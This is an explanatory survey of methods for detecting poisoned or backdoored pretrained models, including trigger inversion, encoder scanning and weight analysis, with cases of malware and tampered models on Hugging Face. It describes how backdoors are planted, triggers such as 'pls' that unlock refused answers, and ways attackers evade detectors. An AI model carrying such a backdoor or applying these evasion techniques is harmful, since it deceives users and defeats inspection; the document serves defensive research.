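# Detecting poisoned pretrained models before transfer learning, and certifying the vendors and open-source releases they come from

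## What is a poisoned pretrained model, and why inspect it before adapting it?

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that one party has trained on a large general dataset and distributes for others to use or adapt. A poisoned model contains a backdoor, which some sources call a trojan. This is hidden behaviour that someone planted deliberately and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The model works normally on every other input. A developer who adapts such a model to a new task may unknowingly carry the backdoor into the finished product.

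Because a poisoned model can pass ordinary accuracy tests, researchers have proposed two remedies. Users can inspect a model before adapting it, or a trusted body can certify the companies and open-source projects that release models, so that users need not inspect the models themselves. Both ideas go back to a 2017 experiment with traffic signs.

### Weights, transfer learning and backdoors

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. Microsoft, in a February 2026 blog post about a backdoor scanner, describes a language model as weights ("large tables of numbers") plus the code that turns those numbers into answers. Training is the process that sets the weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the network as F with parameters Θ, and training as a search for the parameters that make the total error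 on the training examples as small as possible:

Θ* = arg min Σ L(F(x), z)

Here x is a training example, z is its correct label, and L measures how far the network's answer is from that label. The formula measures only how well the network's answers match the labels in the training set, so if someone adds examples with false labels, the same search will find weights that reproduce those labels too.

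Even in 2017, training a neural network from scratch often took weeks on many processors. A developer who started from someone else's weights could get excellent results in a few hours on a single processor. This is called transfer learning. In image recognition, the developer often keeps the early layers of the network, which respond to general features such as edges and shapes, and retrains only the last few. Other times, the developer continues training all the weights on a smaller dataset for the new task. Either way, much of what the original publisher put into the weights stays there.

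Gu and colleagues set the attacker two conditions. The poisoned network must reach the accuracy the user demands on clean test data, because otherwise the user will reject it. Its prediction must also differ from an honestly trained network's on every input that carries the trigger. The attacker chooses the wrong prediction in advance if the attack is targeted, and accepts any wrong prediction if it is untargeted.

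A backdoor's strength is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 poisoned language models in *ToxScreen*. In one of their examples, a model refused to explain how to inflate the popularity of online content artificially, but explained it when "pls" was added to the question. If a tester puts 100 such questions to the model with "pls" attached and gets 95 answers, the attack success rate is 95 per cent. The tester also needs the figure without the trigger, because a model that answers 95 of the 100 questions without it has weak safeguards rather than a backdoor.

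Triggers can be ordinary language as well as odd strings of letters. Hughes and colleagues also used a statement of the current year, a style of slang, and a topic. When the trigger was a topic, the model produced hostile text about a famous person whenever that person came up, and the prompt contained no special word for an inspector to notice.

### Malicious code is a separate problem

A downloaded model usually contains more than weights. It may include loading scripts, descriptive metadata, and a chat template, a short program that arranges a user's messages into the text the model receives. An attacker can hide harmful code in any of these. Microsoft treats this as a familiar kind of risk, with malware scanning as part of the first line of defence.

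Poisoned weights are numbers stored in the same tables and format as a clean model's, so they contain no code for a malware scanner to find. The poisoning has no effect until a user runs the model on an input with the trigger. It is important not to confuse poisoned weights with malicious code, which is a separate problem and the subject of most of the alarming news about public models.

Two cases from 2026 show that even the easier problem, catching malicious code, is not fully under control. A fake copy of an OpenAI release on Hugging Face, the model hub where many developers get their models, had over 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the harm came from a loading script that downloaded data-stealing software. Another repository posed as the language model Qwen2 but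 contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave an attacker access to the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet run, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).

In the third and broadest case, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker had appended a Windows program to the model file after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that software that loads models does not read. In the other campaign, the chat template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script when the user's message contained a certain phrase. To a user,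 this would look like a backdoored model, which behaves normally until the right words appear, but the weights were clean.

Düzgün's tool removes the hidden program and replaces the template without changing the weights. Nobody can repair a poisoned model this way, because the same weights produce both its harmful and its useful behaviour.

### The BadNets experiment

Gu and colleagues studied the risks of using networks trained by someone else. They began with networks that classify handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner of the image as a trigger. In their single-target tests, the poisoned networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's. In another version of the attack, meant to make the network read every marked digit as the next one up, it did so more than 99 per cent of the time.

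Gu and colleagues then backdoored a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were images of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. To plant the backdoor, the researchers added altered pictures with false labels to the training set. With the yellow square as trigger, the backdoored network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a network without the backdoor. It classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

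The last experiment tested transfer learning. Suppose a developer downloads the US network to recognise Swedish signs. The Swedish dataset has five categories and the US one has three, so the developer enlarges the output layer, retrains the last three layers from scratch on Swedish images that contain no trigger, and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Gu and colleagues did this with a clean US network and a poisoned one, then repeated it with versions of the poisoned network whose backdoor they had amplified before the download.

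| Swedish network built on | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Poisoned US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Poisoned US network, amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The poisoned network was more accurate than the unpoisoned one on clean signs, so a developer who compared the two by accuracy, as developers normally do, would have chosen the poisoned one.

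The trigger did much less damage after retraining than in the original network, though. It had cut accuracy to 1.3 per cent in the US version that aimed at random errors, but the retrained Swedish network still got most triggered signs right. The 25 per cent fall that Gu and colleagues give in their abstract fits the amplified network, measured against the honest network's 70.2 per cent. Amplification strengthened the attack but also lowered accuracy on clean signs below the honest network's. At the strongest setting they tried, it fell to 59.4 per cent, which a careful buyer might well have noticed.

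The experiment was also easier for the attacker because the developer left most of the network unchanged. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) object that people who adapt language models usually retrain all the weights, and show that a backdoor can survive this too. They poisoned general-purpose language models without knowing what later users would do with them, and the backdoors worked after fine-tuning on a wide range of classification tasks. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe that fine-tuning easily erases many earlier backdoors, and present one that survives it. They tested four pretrained models on six later tasks, and the attack success rate was close to 100 per cent on most of the tasks.

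Some backdoors fade during fine-tuning, but developers cannot rely on fine-tuning to clean a model, especially when the attacker expected it and prepared for it.

### What Gu and colleagues recommended

In 2017 the most popular source of pretrained image models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 of them. Gu and colleagues examined how people found and downloaded these models, and saw that checksums were sometimes missing or wrong. They recommended that users get pretrained models from trusted sources, through channels that strongly guarantee that nobody has altered the files on the way, and that repositories require digital signatures on models. They also recommended that researchers look for ways to detect backdoors in the networks themselves, perhaps by finding parts of a network that stay inactive during normal testing and examining what they do.

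Inspection follows from the call for detection research, and certification from the advice about trusted sources and signatures. But certification also has to establish who decides that a source deserves trust, and on what evidence, which Gu and colleagues left open. A signature alone is not enough, because it can show that a file came from a certain publisher and has not changed since, but a publisher who poisons a model can sign it too.

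### What an inspector has to work with

The largest organised attempt at detection was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt a general model that somebody else built, and have little or no view of the training data and process. Filtering poisoned examples out of a dataset helps the company that trains the model, but a company that downloads the model can't do this because it never sees the dataset.

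If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the inspector has the weights. The inspector can then run the model on any input, observe its internal signals as it runs, compute how slight changes to the input would change the output, or examine the weights without running the model. A customer who can reach a model only through a company's online service can do far less.

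Hughes and colleagues assume the inspector has no training data, no knowledge of the trigger, no trusted clean model of the same kind for comparison, and no certainty that the model is poisoned. They criticise earlier detection research for granting the inspector one or another of these. They do assume the inspector knows which behaviour to worry about, for instance that a model might stop refusing harmful requests. Microsoft argues that a practical scanner should assume nothing about either the trigger or the behaviour. This difference matters when comparing results, because searching for a known kind of harm is a much smaller task than searching for any harm at all.

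Methods also differ in the clean samples they need. Public models sometimes come with a public test set, and the user may have private data as well. Often the inspector has little data they can trust, so some methods aim at data-free detection, which needs no clean samples of the training or test data. Many pretrained models are also harder to inspect because they are encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers and leave classification to a later stage. An encoder has no stop-sign category for a sticker to trigger, so the inspector has to find the backdoor before the task it will eventually disrupt exists.

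Trying out triggers can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Hughes and colleagues ran about 24,000 single-token candidates (words or pieces of words) through their models. Those tokens could form about 8 × 10²¹ five-token phrases, and a trigger can also be a style or a topic.

Inspecting a pretrained model early, even though its final use is still unknown, is attractive mainly because it saves work. Thousands of developers may adapt the same model, and if each of them has to check the result, each repeats the same work and most will not do it. A model hub or a public laboratory could check the original once, and that check could serve every later use. Reese and colleagues point out that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it relies on, which is another reason to share the work.

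Inspecting a model before adapting it helps in two other ways. Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem, so it is usually sensible to discard a model that fails inspection, and doing so before adaptation wastes much less work. An unadapted model may also be easier to examine. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports Microsoft's observation that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implants of the kind its researchers built tend to make large changes in a few places. A small implant therefore probably stands out less after fine-tuning has changed the weights around it. An early check cannot detect poison introduced later, for example through the fine-tuning data, and its result may not hold for the adapted model.

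### Poisoned weights in real use

The best-known public demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, altered an open language model, GPT-J-6B, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The model answered other questions as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. On ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 per cent.

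That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen concerns toxic language, which a false belief about the moon landing had no reason to affect. Still, benchmarks can miss this kind of tampering, since none can include every fact that somebody might want to falsify. PoisonGPT showed that a tampered model could sit on a public hub and pass a routine test. It did not involve transfer learning, so it added nothing to what earlier experiments had shown about whether adapted models inherit the tampering.

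PoisonGPT did no known harm. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the repository, and Huynh thought that the people who downloaded it knew about the tampering and wanted to study it. The page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI, but it did not warn that the model gave false answers. Hugging Face's spokeswoman pointed out that Mithril was preparing to sell a product that would prove where a model came from, but she agreed that current ways of examining models could miss important behaviour.

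Other examples of poisoned weights on public hubs are similar. Shen and colleagues published their poisoned language model on Hugging Face and reported it to the company, which confirmed the threat. Pogorelec reports that when Microsoft's researchers demonstrated a new backdoor for AI agents in November 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers use it. There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker's poisoned weights, as opposed to malicious code in the same download, harming someone who adapted the model in good faith.

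The record supports the claim that attackers currently prefer malicious code, which is easier to profit from and easier to notice, but it is weak evidence of how many poisoned models are in circulation. A company infected by data-stealing software has a fair chance of finding out, whereas one whose classifier fails on a few inputs chosen by an attacker may put it down to ordinary error. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository on Hugging Face, but it searched only for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it would have missed poisoned weights. Banerjee, writing in a newsletter from the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, similarly notes that few successful sabotage operations are known, but that victims are reluctant to publicise them and attackers have no reason to, so the known cases may be the ones that worked least well.

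Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to planting a backdoor. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook produced backdoors for under $30 each.

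## Can an inspector recover a hidden trigger by working backwards from the model?

An inspector often can, provided the trigger is small and looks much the same every time. In a method called trigger inversion, the inspector picks a result that an attacker might want, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, and has a computer search for the smallest change to the input that produces it. The computer uses the model's weights to calculate which slight changes to the input would make that result more likely, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

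### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and applied it to image classifiers. The paper assumes that the inspector has the finished network and a set of correctly labelled images, but knows nothing about the trigger.

Trigger recovery relies on the backdoor being a shortcut to the attacker's label. Making a clean network classify every kind of traffic sign as a speed limit, with the same change to each image, takes many altered pixels, but a sticker is enough if the network is poisoned. The smallest change that sends every image to the attacker's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, while the other labels need much larger changes.

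For each label t, the search builds a candidate trigger out of a pattern d, which is a full image's worth of colours, and a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern covers each pixel. An image x with the candidate trigger on it becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely, and where it is 0 the pixel stays as it was. Values in between blend the two, which lets the computer adjust the mask gradually instead of switching pixels on and off. The search looks for the m and d that make this sum, taken over the clean images, as small as possible:

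L(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image, L is the same error measure used in training, computed here against t, and |m| is the mask's size, the sum of all its values, so a solid square of four pixels by four has a size of 16. λ sets how heavily the search penalises size, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate makes the network classify more than 99 per cent of the clean images as t. Without the penalty, the search could paste a complete picture of a speed limit sign over every image, which would work on any network and so would not be evidence of a hidden trigger.

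After running the search for every label, the inspector has a list of trigger sizes and needs to decide whether one of them is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse scores each label like this:

score = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the sizes' distances from their median. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspicious if its score is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

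Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network has ten labels and the search returns masks of size 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. The median is 99.5 and the MAD is 2.5. The last label's mask is 79.5 below the median, so its score is 79.5 ÷ (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21, far above the threshold. The next smallest mask, 95, scores only 1.2. An ordinary standard deviation would have given the last label a score of about 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

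The test needs a fair number of labels. If a network has only two, each is equally far from the median, so both score 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.4826), however small one of the triggers is. The test also assumes that most labels are clean, since backdoors for most of them would shift the median.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six poisoned networks and their clean counterparts. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square covering about 1 per cent of the image, and got the other two from the creators of an earlier attack. Every poisoned network had a label that scored above 3, while no label in a clean network scored above 2. The method was less precise at identifying the attacker's chosen label. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones.

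Trigger inversion also gives the inspector a candidate trigger to look at and test. The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5 per cent of images, slightly better than the originals, but did not always resemble them closely.

| Poisoned network | Labels | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
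| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger from earlier attack | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger from earlier attack | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one. In the last two, it appeared in a different place, looked different, and was less than a fifth of the size. Wang and colleagues explain that a network may not learn the exact shape it was shown, and that the size penalty removes any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. An inspector can therefore learn that a small trigger exists without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

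### Encoders have no labels to search

Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to work through, but an encoder has none because it produces only embeddings. These are lists of numbers for a later classifier to use.

Training a classifier on top of the encoder and scanning that instead can miss the trigger, as Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They poisoned an encoder so that any image with the trigger got almost the same embedding as a photograph of the digit one from a collection of house numbers, then built three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave the house-number classifier a score of 2.18, just over the threshold. The other two classifiers, one for objects and animals and one for traffic signs, scored 1.23 and 1.49 and would have passed. No label stood out in either because neither has a category for the digit one.

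To catch the backdoor this way, the inspector would have to guess which task the attacker targeted. Some applications have no classifier to scan, because they compare an image's embedding with the embeddings of several captions and pick the closest caption.

DECREE, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, detects poisoning by how similar a trigger makes the embeddings of different images, rather than by their labels. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In a clean encoder, random images had an average similarity of 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a poisoned encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99, because the attack moves the embedding of every triggered image towards the same target.

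DECREE searches for the smallest mask and pattern that make the embeddings of different images nearly identical, with an average similarity above 0.99. This doesn't require knowing what the shared embedding means. DECREE then divides the size of the mask by the largest size an input could have, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 poisoned. It detected 330 of the poisoned encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. Accuracy ranged from 97.7 to 99.1 per cent, depending on which dataset the attacker's target came from. The three encoders it missed were all in one group of twelve, where the attacker had tied the trigger to several differently worded captions instead of one image, which made the triggered embeddings less tightly clustered.

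A DECREE scan took 15 to 20 seconds, compared with roughly 2 to 10 minutes for the older scanners, which also needed a trained classifier first. DECREE is faster mainly because it runs one search per encoder instead of one per label. It also worked with images from outside the encoder's training data, which matters for public models whose training data is private.

These results are very good, but most of the encoders were small. Two-thirds of the poisoned ones were trained on CIFAR-10, a research dataset of tiny images. Most of the attacks also used the kind of trigger DECREE looks for, a fixed patch that works on any image. Feng and colleagues found that DECREE may miss triggers spread across the whole image, as well as some stealthier attacks.

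Feng and colleagues also built an encoder to evade DECREE by training it to keep the triggered embeddings apart. It evaded detection with a score of 0.14, but the attack success rate on a later task fell from 99.9 to 69.9 per cent. They count this drop in DECREE's favour. Evasion does weaken the attack, but an attacker who needs to fool a system only once might accept a 70 per cent success rate.

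### Text encoders

DECREE can't recover triggers made of text, because its search relies on slight changes, such as making a pixel a little brighter, and there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. The inspector also doesn't know the trigger's length.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) presents AMDET, a method for the text encoders in models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Many image generators also use these encoders. An encoder first converts each token in a sentence into a list of numbers, which can be adjusted gradually. AMDET inserts one extra list near the start of each sentence and adjusts it. The result acts like the trigger inside the model, but it is not a phrase that an attacker could type.

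The search has three aims. The first is to make the model's representations of all the words in a sentence resemble one another, because Wang and colleagues noticed that a trigger has this effect. Normally the model gives much of its attention to a marker at the beginning of the sentence, but in a poisoned model the trigger draws that attention instead, and its meaning dominates the rest. The second aim is to move the sentence's overall meaning away from the original. The third is to make the model disagree with an "anchor", an official or earlier version of the same model that the inspector assumes is clean.

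The search can also find triggers in clean models. Wang and colleagues found an input with backdoor-like effects, known as a natural trojan, in OpenAI's official CLIP. They distinguish natural trojans from planted backdoors by changing the recovered numbers slightly and measuring the search's error, which rises smoothly in all directions around a planted backdoor but changes irregularly around a natural trojan.

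AMDET was tested on 1,800 poisoned models, with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, and 1,800 clean ones, all fine-tuned from CLIP or two similar models. On average, it caught 88.9 per cent of the poisoned models, and 91.9 per cent of the models it flagged were poisoned. The F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 89.9 per cent. A scan took about five and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

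AMDET's error rates varied between models, which the averages don't show. On SigLIP, one of the two CLIP-like models, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the poisoned models. On CLIP it missed fewer than a tenth, but in one set of tests its results imply that it flagged about 40 of 300 clean models. A hub that scanned every upload would find that 13 per cent false positive rate hard to accept.

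AMDET's anchor is a more serious limitation because it depends on a trusted clean model. When Wang and colleagues removed the anchor from the search, AMDET detected no poisoned models. Hughes and colleagues object to assuming that a trusted clean model is available. The assumption is reasonable if a stranger has fine-tuned a well-known model and the inspector has the original. It doesn't help if the original itself may be poisoned, which is the most important case when a single check is meant to protect everyone downstream.

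### What the TrojAI teams added

Research teams in TrojAI, the US detection programme, made trigger inversion faster and extended it to harder cases. Neural Cleanse finishes the search for one label before starting the next. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, switches between labels after short turns and favours those whose candidate triggers are already small or shrinking quickly. It also picks some labels at random, so it can return to those that start slowly. In one poisoned model, the attacker's label had a larger trigger than many others for several rounds before it stood out. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with methods that search every label in full.

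For text, the same team replaced each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, so the search can shift gradually from one word towards another. But it often ends with a blend of thousands of words, which nobody could type. A tool called DBS pushes the search towards a single word, loosening and tightening this pressure as it goes. Another, PICCOLO, takes the most likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. The team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models and measured a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

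Scanning an object detector, which finds and labels several things in one picture, involves searching many more combinations, because the trigger could make the model mislabel any object as any other. Some existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the programme's limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the regions of the picture where the model might see an object, then concentrates on those whose predictions are already shifting towards the suspect label. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for adapted versions of older scanners.

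In a model that answers questions about pictures, an attacker can split the trigger so that the backdoor activates only when a patch is in the picture and a certain word is in the question. Searching for either part alone finds little. TIJO, a method from the research institute SRI, searches for both together and raised the ROC-AUC for detecting these backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

Other work dealt with false alarms, which can arise when two classes are so alike that a small, innocent change turns one into the other. Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue team, identifies the internal signals that ordinarily distinguish the two classes and compares them with the signals the recovered trigger changes. If they largely match, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent.

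TrojAI tested scanners in a series of rounds, each with its own set of models, and results depended heavily on who built the scanner. In the image and text rounds, the Purdue team's inversion methods had ROC-AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96. An Indiana University team's ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 on many of the same rounds. The programme also extended inversion to large language models, where a scanner can search for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger.

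### Triggers that are a style or a sentence structure

All of these searches are much harder when the trigger has no fixed form. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier methods assume a static pattern in the input, and fail when the trigger is a change in the style of an image. A photo filter, for example, alters each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. The paper's tool, FeatureRE, also searches the network's internal signals, where triggered images have something in common even when their pixels differ. Its detection accuracy was 93 per cent.

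Text has the same problem. An attacker can train a model to misbehave whenever a sentence has a certain grammatical structure. For example, the attacker can rewrite "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the second version activates the backdoor. Other sentences with the same structure may share hardly any words with it, so there is no trigger phrase to recover.

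Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, avoid the problem by leaving the text alone and changing the model. They reason that a backdoor is a set of internal connections that normally lie dormant. The right trigger activates them, but so might a small, well-chosen change to the weights. CLIBE works like this:

1. Collect ordinary texts that the suspect model classifies confidently, for example from Wikipedia.
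2. Choose a pair of labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Using at most 80 of the toxic texts, find a small change to the weights in one layer that makes the model call them non-toxic.
3. Try the altered model on toxic texts that played no part in step 2. For each one, record how strongly the model prefers "non-toxic" to any other label.
4. Measure how widely these results vary, and repeat the process for every pair of labels.

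In a clean model, a small change that works on 80 texts affects other texts unevenly. In a poisoned model, it tends to activate the backdoor, which treats all texts alike. CLIBE measures the spread of the results as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of results in each of a series of equal intervals. Entropy is low when the results cluster, and CLIBE flags a model if any pair of labels has an entropy below 2.0. In one comparison, a poisoned model scored 1.11 and a clean one 2.89.

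The Purdue team reported a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on triggers of this kind as well, but Zeng and colleagues found that its success depended on which clean sentences the inspector started from, and that a random choice would seldom work well. Across eight sets of models with grammatical triggers, PICCOLO's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.16 to 0.81 and CLIBE's from 0.91 to 1.00. If anything, the comparison favored the older tools, because Zeng and colleagues set each one's threshold to suit the test data.

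However, inversion sometimes matched or nearly matched CLIBE. In one of the eight sets, both DBS and CLIBE detected every model with a style trigger. When a grammatical trigger worked only on texts from one category, CLIBE caught just 58 per cent of the poisoned models and PICCOLO caught 54 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on models that people were already using, which gives it an advantage over most tools of this kind. They scanned 49 language models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and CLIBE flagged three for scoring below its threshold. Two were only just below it, at around 1.9, and made few mistakes when the researchers tried possible triggers on them. The third, a filter for toxic comments, scored 1.1 and had over 190,000 downloads in one month in 2024. It misclassified 96 per cent of test comments when they were followed by text from a language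 model, which attackers can use as a trigger.

Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor but don't claim to have proved it. Their test shows that the filter is easy to fool in a particular way, but not that someone made it so on purpose. A badly trained filter might also be less likely to flag an insult followed by a long, bland passage. The researchers reported the model to Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested discussing it on the site's forum. A hub that wanted to act on scan results would need a better procedure.

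CLIBE mostly inspects classifiers already fine-tuned for a task, so it suits a user who downloads a finished classifier better than one who downloads a general model to adapt. Zeng and colleagues also adapted it to models that write text, but only to detect backdoors that make the output toxic. In slides for their 2025 conference talk, they say it would be hard to extend the method to backdoors that make a model produce one fixed passage.

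### What inversion assumes and what it costs

Nearly every method here assumes that a planted trigger is smaller, or easier to reach, than anything a clean model contains. A team at Indiana University built an attack called GRASP that makes the trigger harder to reach by changing how the model responds to inputs close to it. The backdoor still works, but a search that proceeds by small improvements no longer finds the trigger.

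The methods also assume that the inspector knows what form the trigger takes. A search for a patch won't find a photo filter, and a search for a phrase is unlikely to find a sentence structure. Most also assume that the trigger works on every input. If it works only on inputs from one category, the inspector has to search every pair of labels instead of every label. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the network with 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, searching every pair would take about 278 days.

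| Method | What it inspects | Time per model on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Image classifier with 1,283 labels | 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut |
| DECREE | Image encoder | 15 to 20 seconds |
| AMDET | Text encoder | About 5.6 minutes |
| CLIBE | Text classifier with 2 to 4 labels | 6 to 13 minutes |

The shortcut for Neural Cleanse stops each label's search early, then completes the search only for the 100 most promising labels and a random sample of 100 others. For the two largest networks in the same experiments, a full search could take up to 17 days.

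The newer methods need little compute to scan a single model, and the compute needed to scan a whole hub is not prohibitive. If each of the 3.27 million public repositories that Düzgün counted on Hugging Face took as long as an AMDET scan, about 420 graphics cards could scan them all in a month. In practice, it would take more compute, because many of those models are far larger than a CLIP text encoder and a thorough inspector would have to run a separate search for each form of trigger that an attacker might have chosen.

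## Can poisoning be detected from the weights alone, or by comparing models?

Both approaches have worked well on small models, usually when the inspector also has other models whose history is known. Weight analysis looks for signs of poisoning in the parameters without running the model on any inputs, so it doesn't require a guess about the trigger's form, as trigger inversion does. The inspector still needs a way to distinguish those signs from the ordinary differences between clean models.

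### Unusual weights

A backdoor can leave a mark in a model's weights. In one test from TrojAI, the US detection programme, a team at the University of California, San Diego, examined only the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each label. To score a label, the network multiplies each weight in its row by the strength of the matching feature in the image and adds up the results. The row for stop signs needs large weights only for the features of stop signs. But for a sticker to make the network label any picture a speed limit sign, the speed limit row must produce a high score whatever else the picture contains, so positive weights build up in that row.

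The team added up each row and checked whether one total was an outlier, using a standard measure called Dixon's Q:

Q = (largest total − next largest) ÷ (largest total − smallest)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine of a network's ten rows have totals from 4.0 to 5.2, and the tenth has a total of 9.0. Q is the gap between the two highest totals, 3.8, divided by the full range, 5.0, which gives 0.76. With ten ordinary values, Q would exceed 0.47 less than 5 per cent of the time.

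This takes almost no computing, but it assumes that the trigger works on every image and that the features reaching the last layer are never negative. Rows also vary more in some network designs than in others, so the right threshold depends on the design. Most weight analysis in TrojAI therefore used a second, smaller model to learn the warning signs from examples:

1. Collect models that are known to be clean or poisoned, preferably with the same design and task as the suspect.
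2. Reduce each model's weights to a list of statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, how widely the weights vary, and how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
3. Train a classifier to tell the clean models' lists from the poisoned models' lists.
4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect and give them to the classifier, which returns a probability that the suspect is poisoned.

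A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley worked this way. Another TrojAI method skips the statistics and uses individual weights:

probability of poisoning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a·w + b))

Here w is a list of weights from the suspect model, a sets how much each one counts, and b is a constant. Training on the known models sets a and b. A network can have millions of weights, but there may be only a few hundred models to learn from, so the method keeps the 25 most informative layers or parts of layers, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

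| TrojAI task | ROC-AUC using statistics | ROC-AUC using individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Agents trained by reward, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained by reward, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Both methods did well except on object detectors, where using individual weights was barely better than guessing. Another TrojAI method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on the same task, so the backdoors were detectable. The Berkeley team's results on networks that classify malware also varied, from 0.99 in two rounds to 0.72 in a third. The team's detector was occasionally very confident and wrong, which ROC-AUC doesn't capture because it measures only how well a detector ranks models.

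Individual weights are also hard to compare because the same network can have its weights in different orders. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the network's behavior. An attacker could shuffle the neurons deliberately, and networks that start training from different random weights have their neurons in different orders anyway. One solution is to sort the weights in each part of the network by value. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign classifiers. However, sorting discards information about position, and it made results worse for some TrojAI networks, most of which had started from existing pretrained weights and so already had their neurons in matching order.

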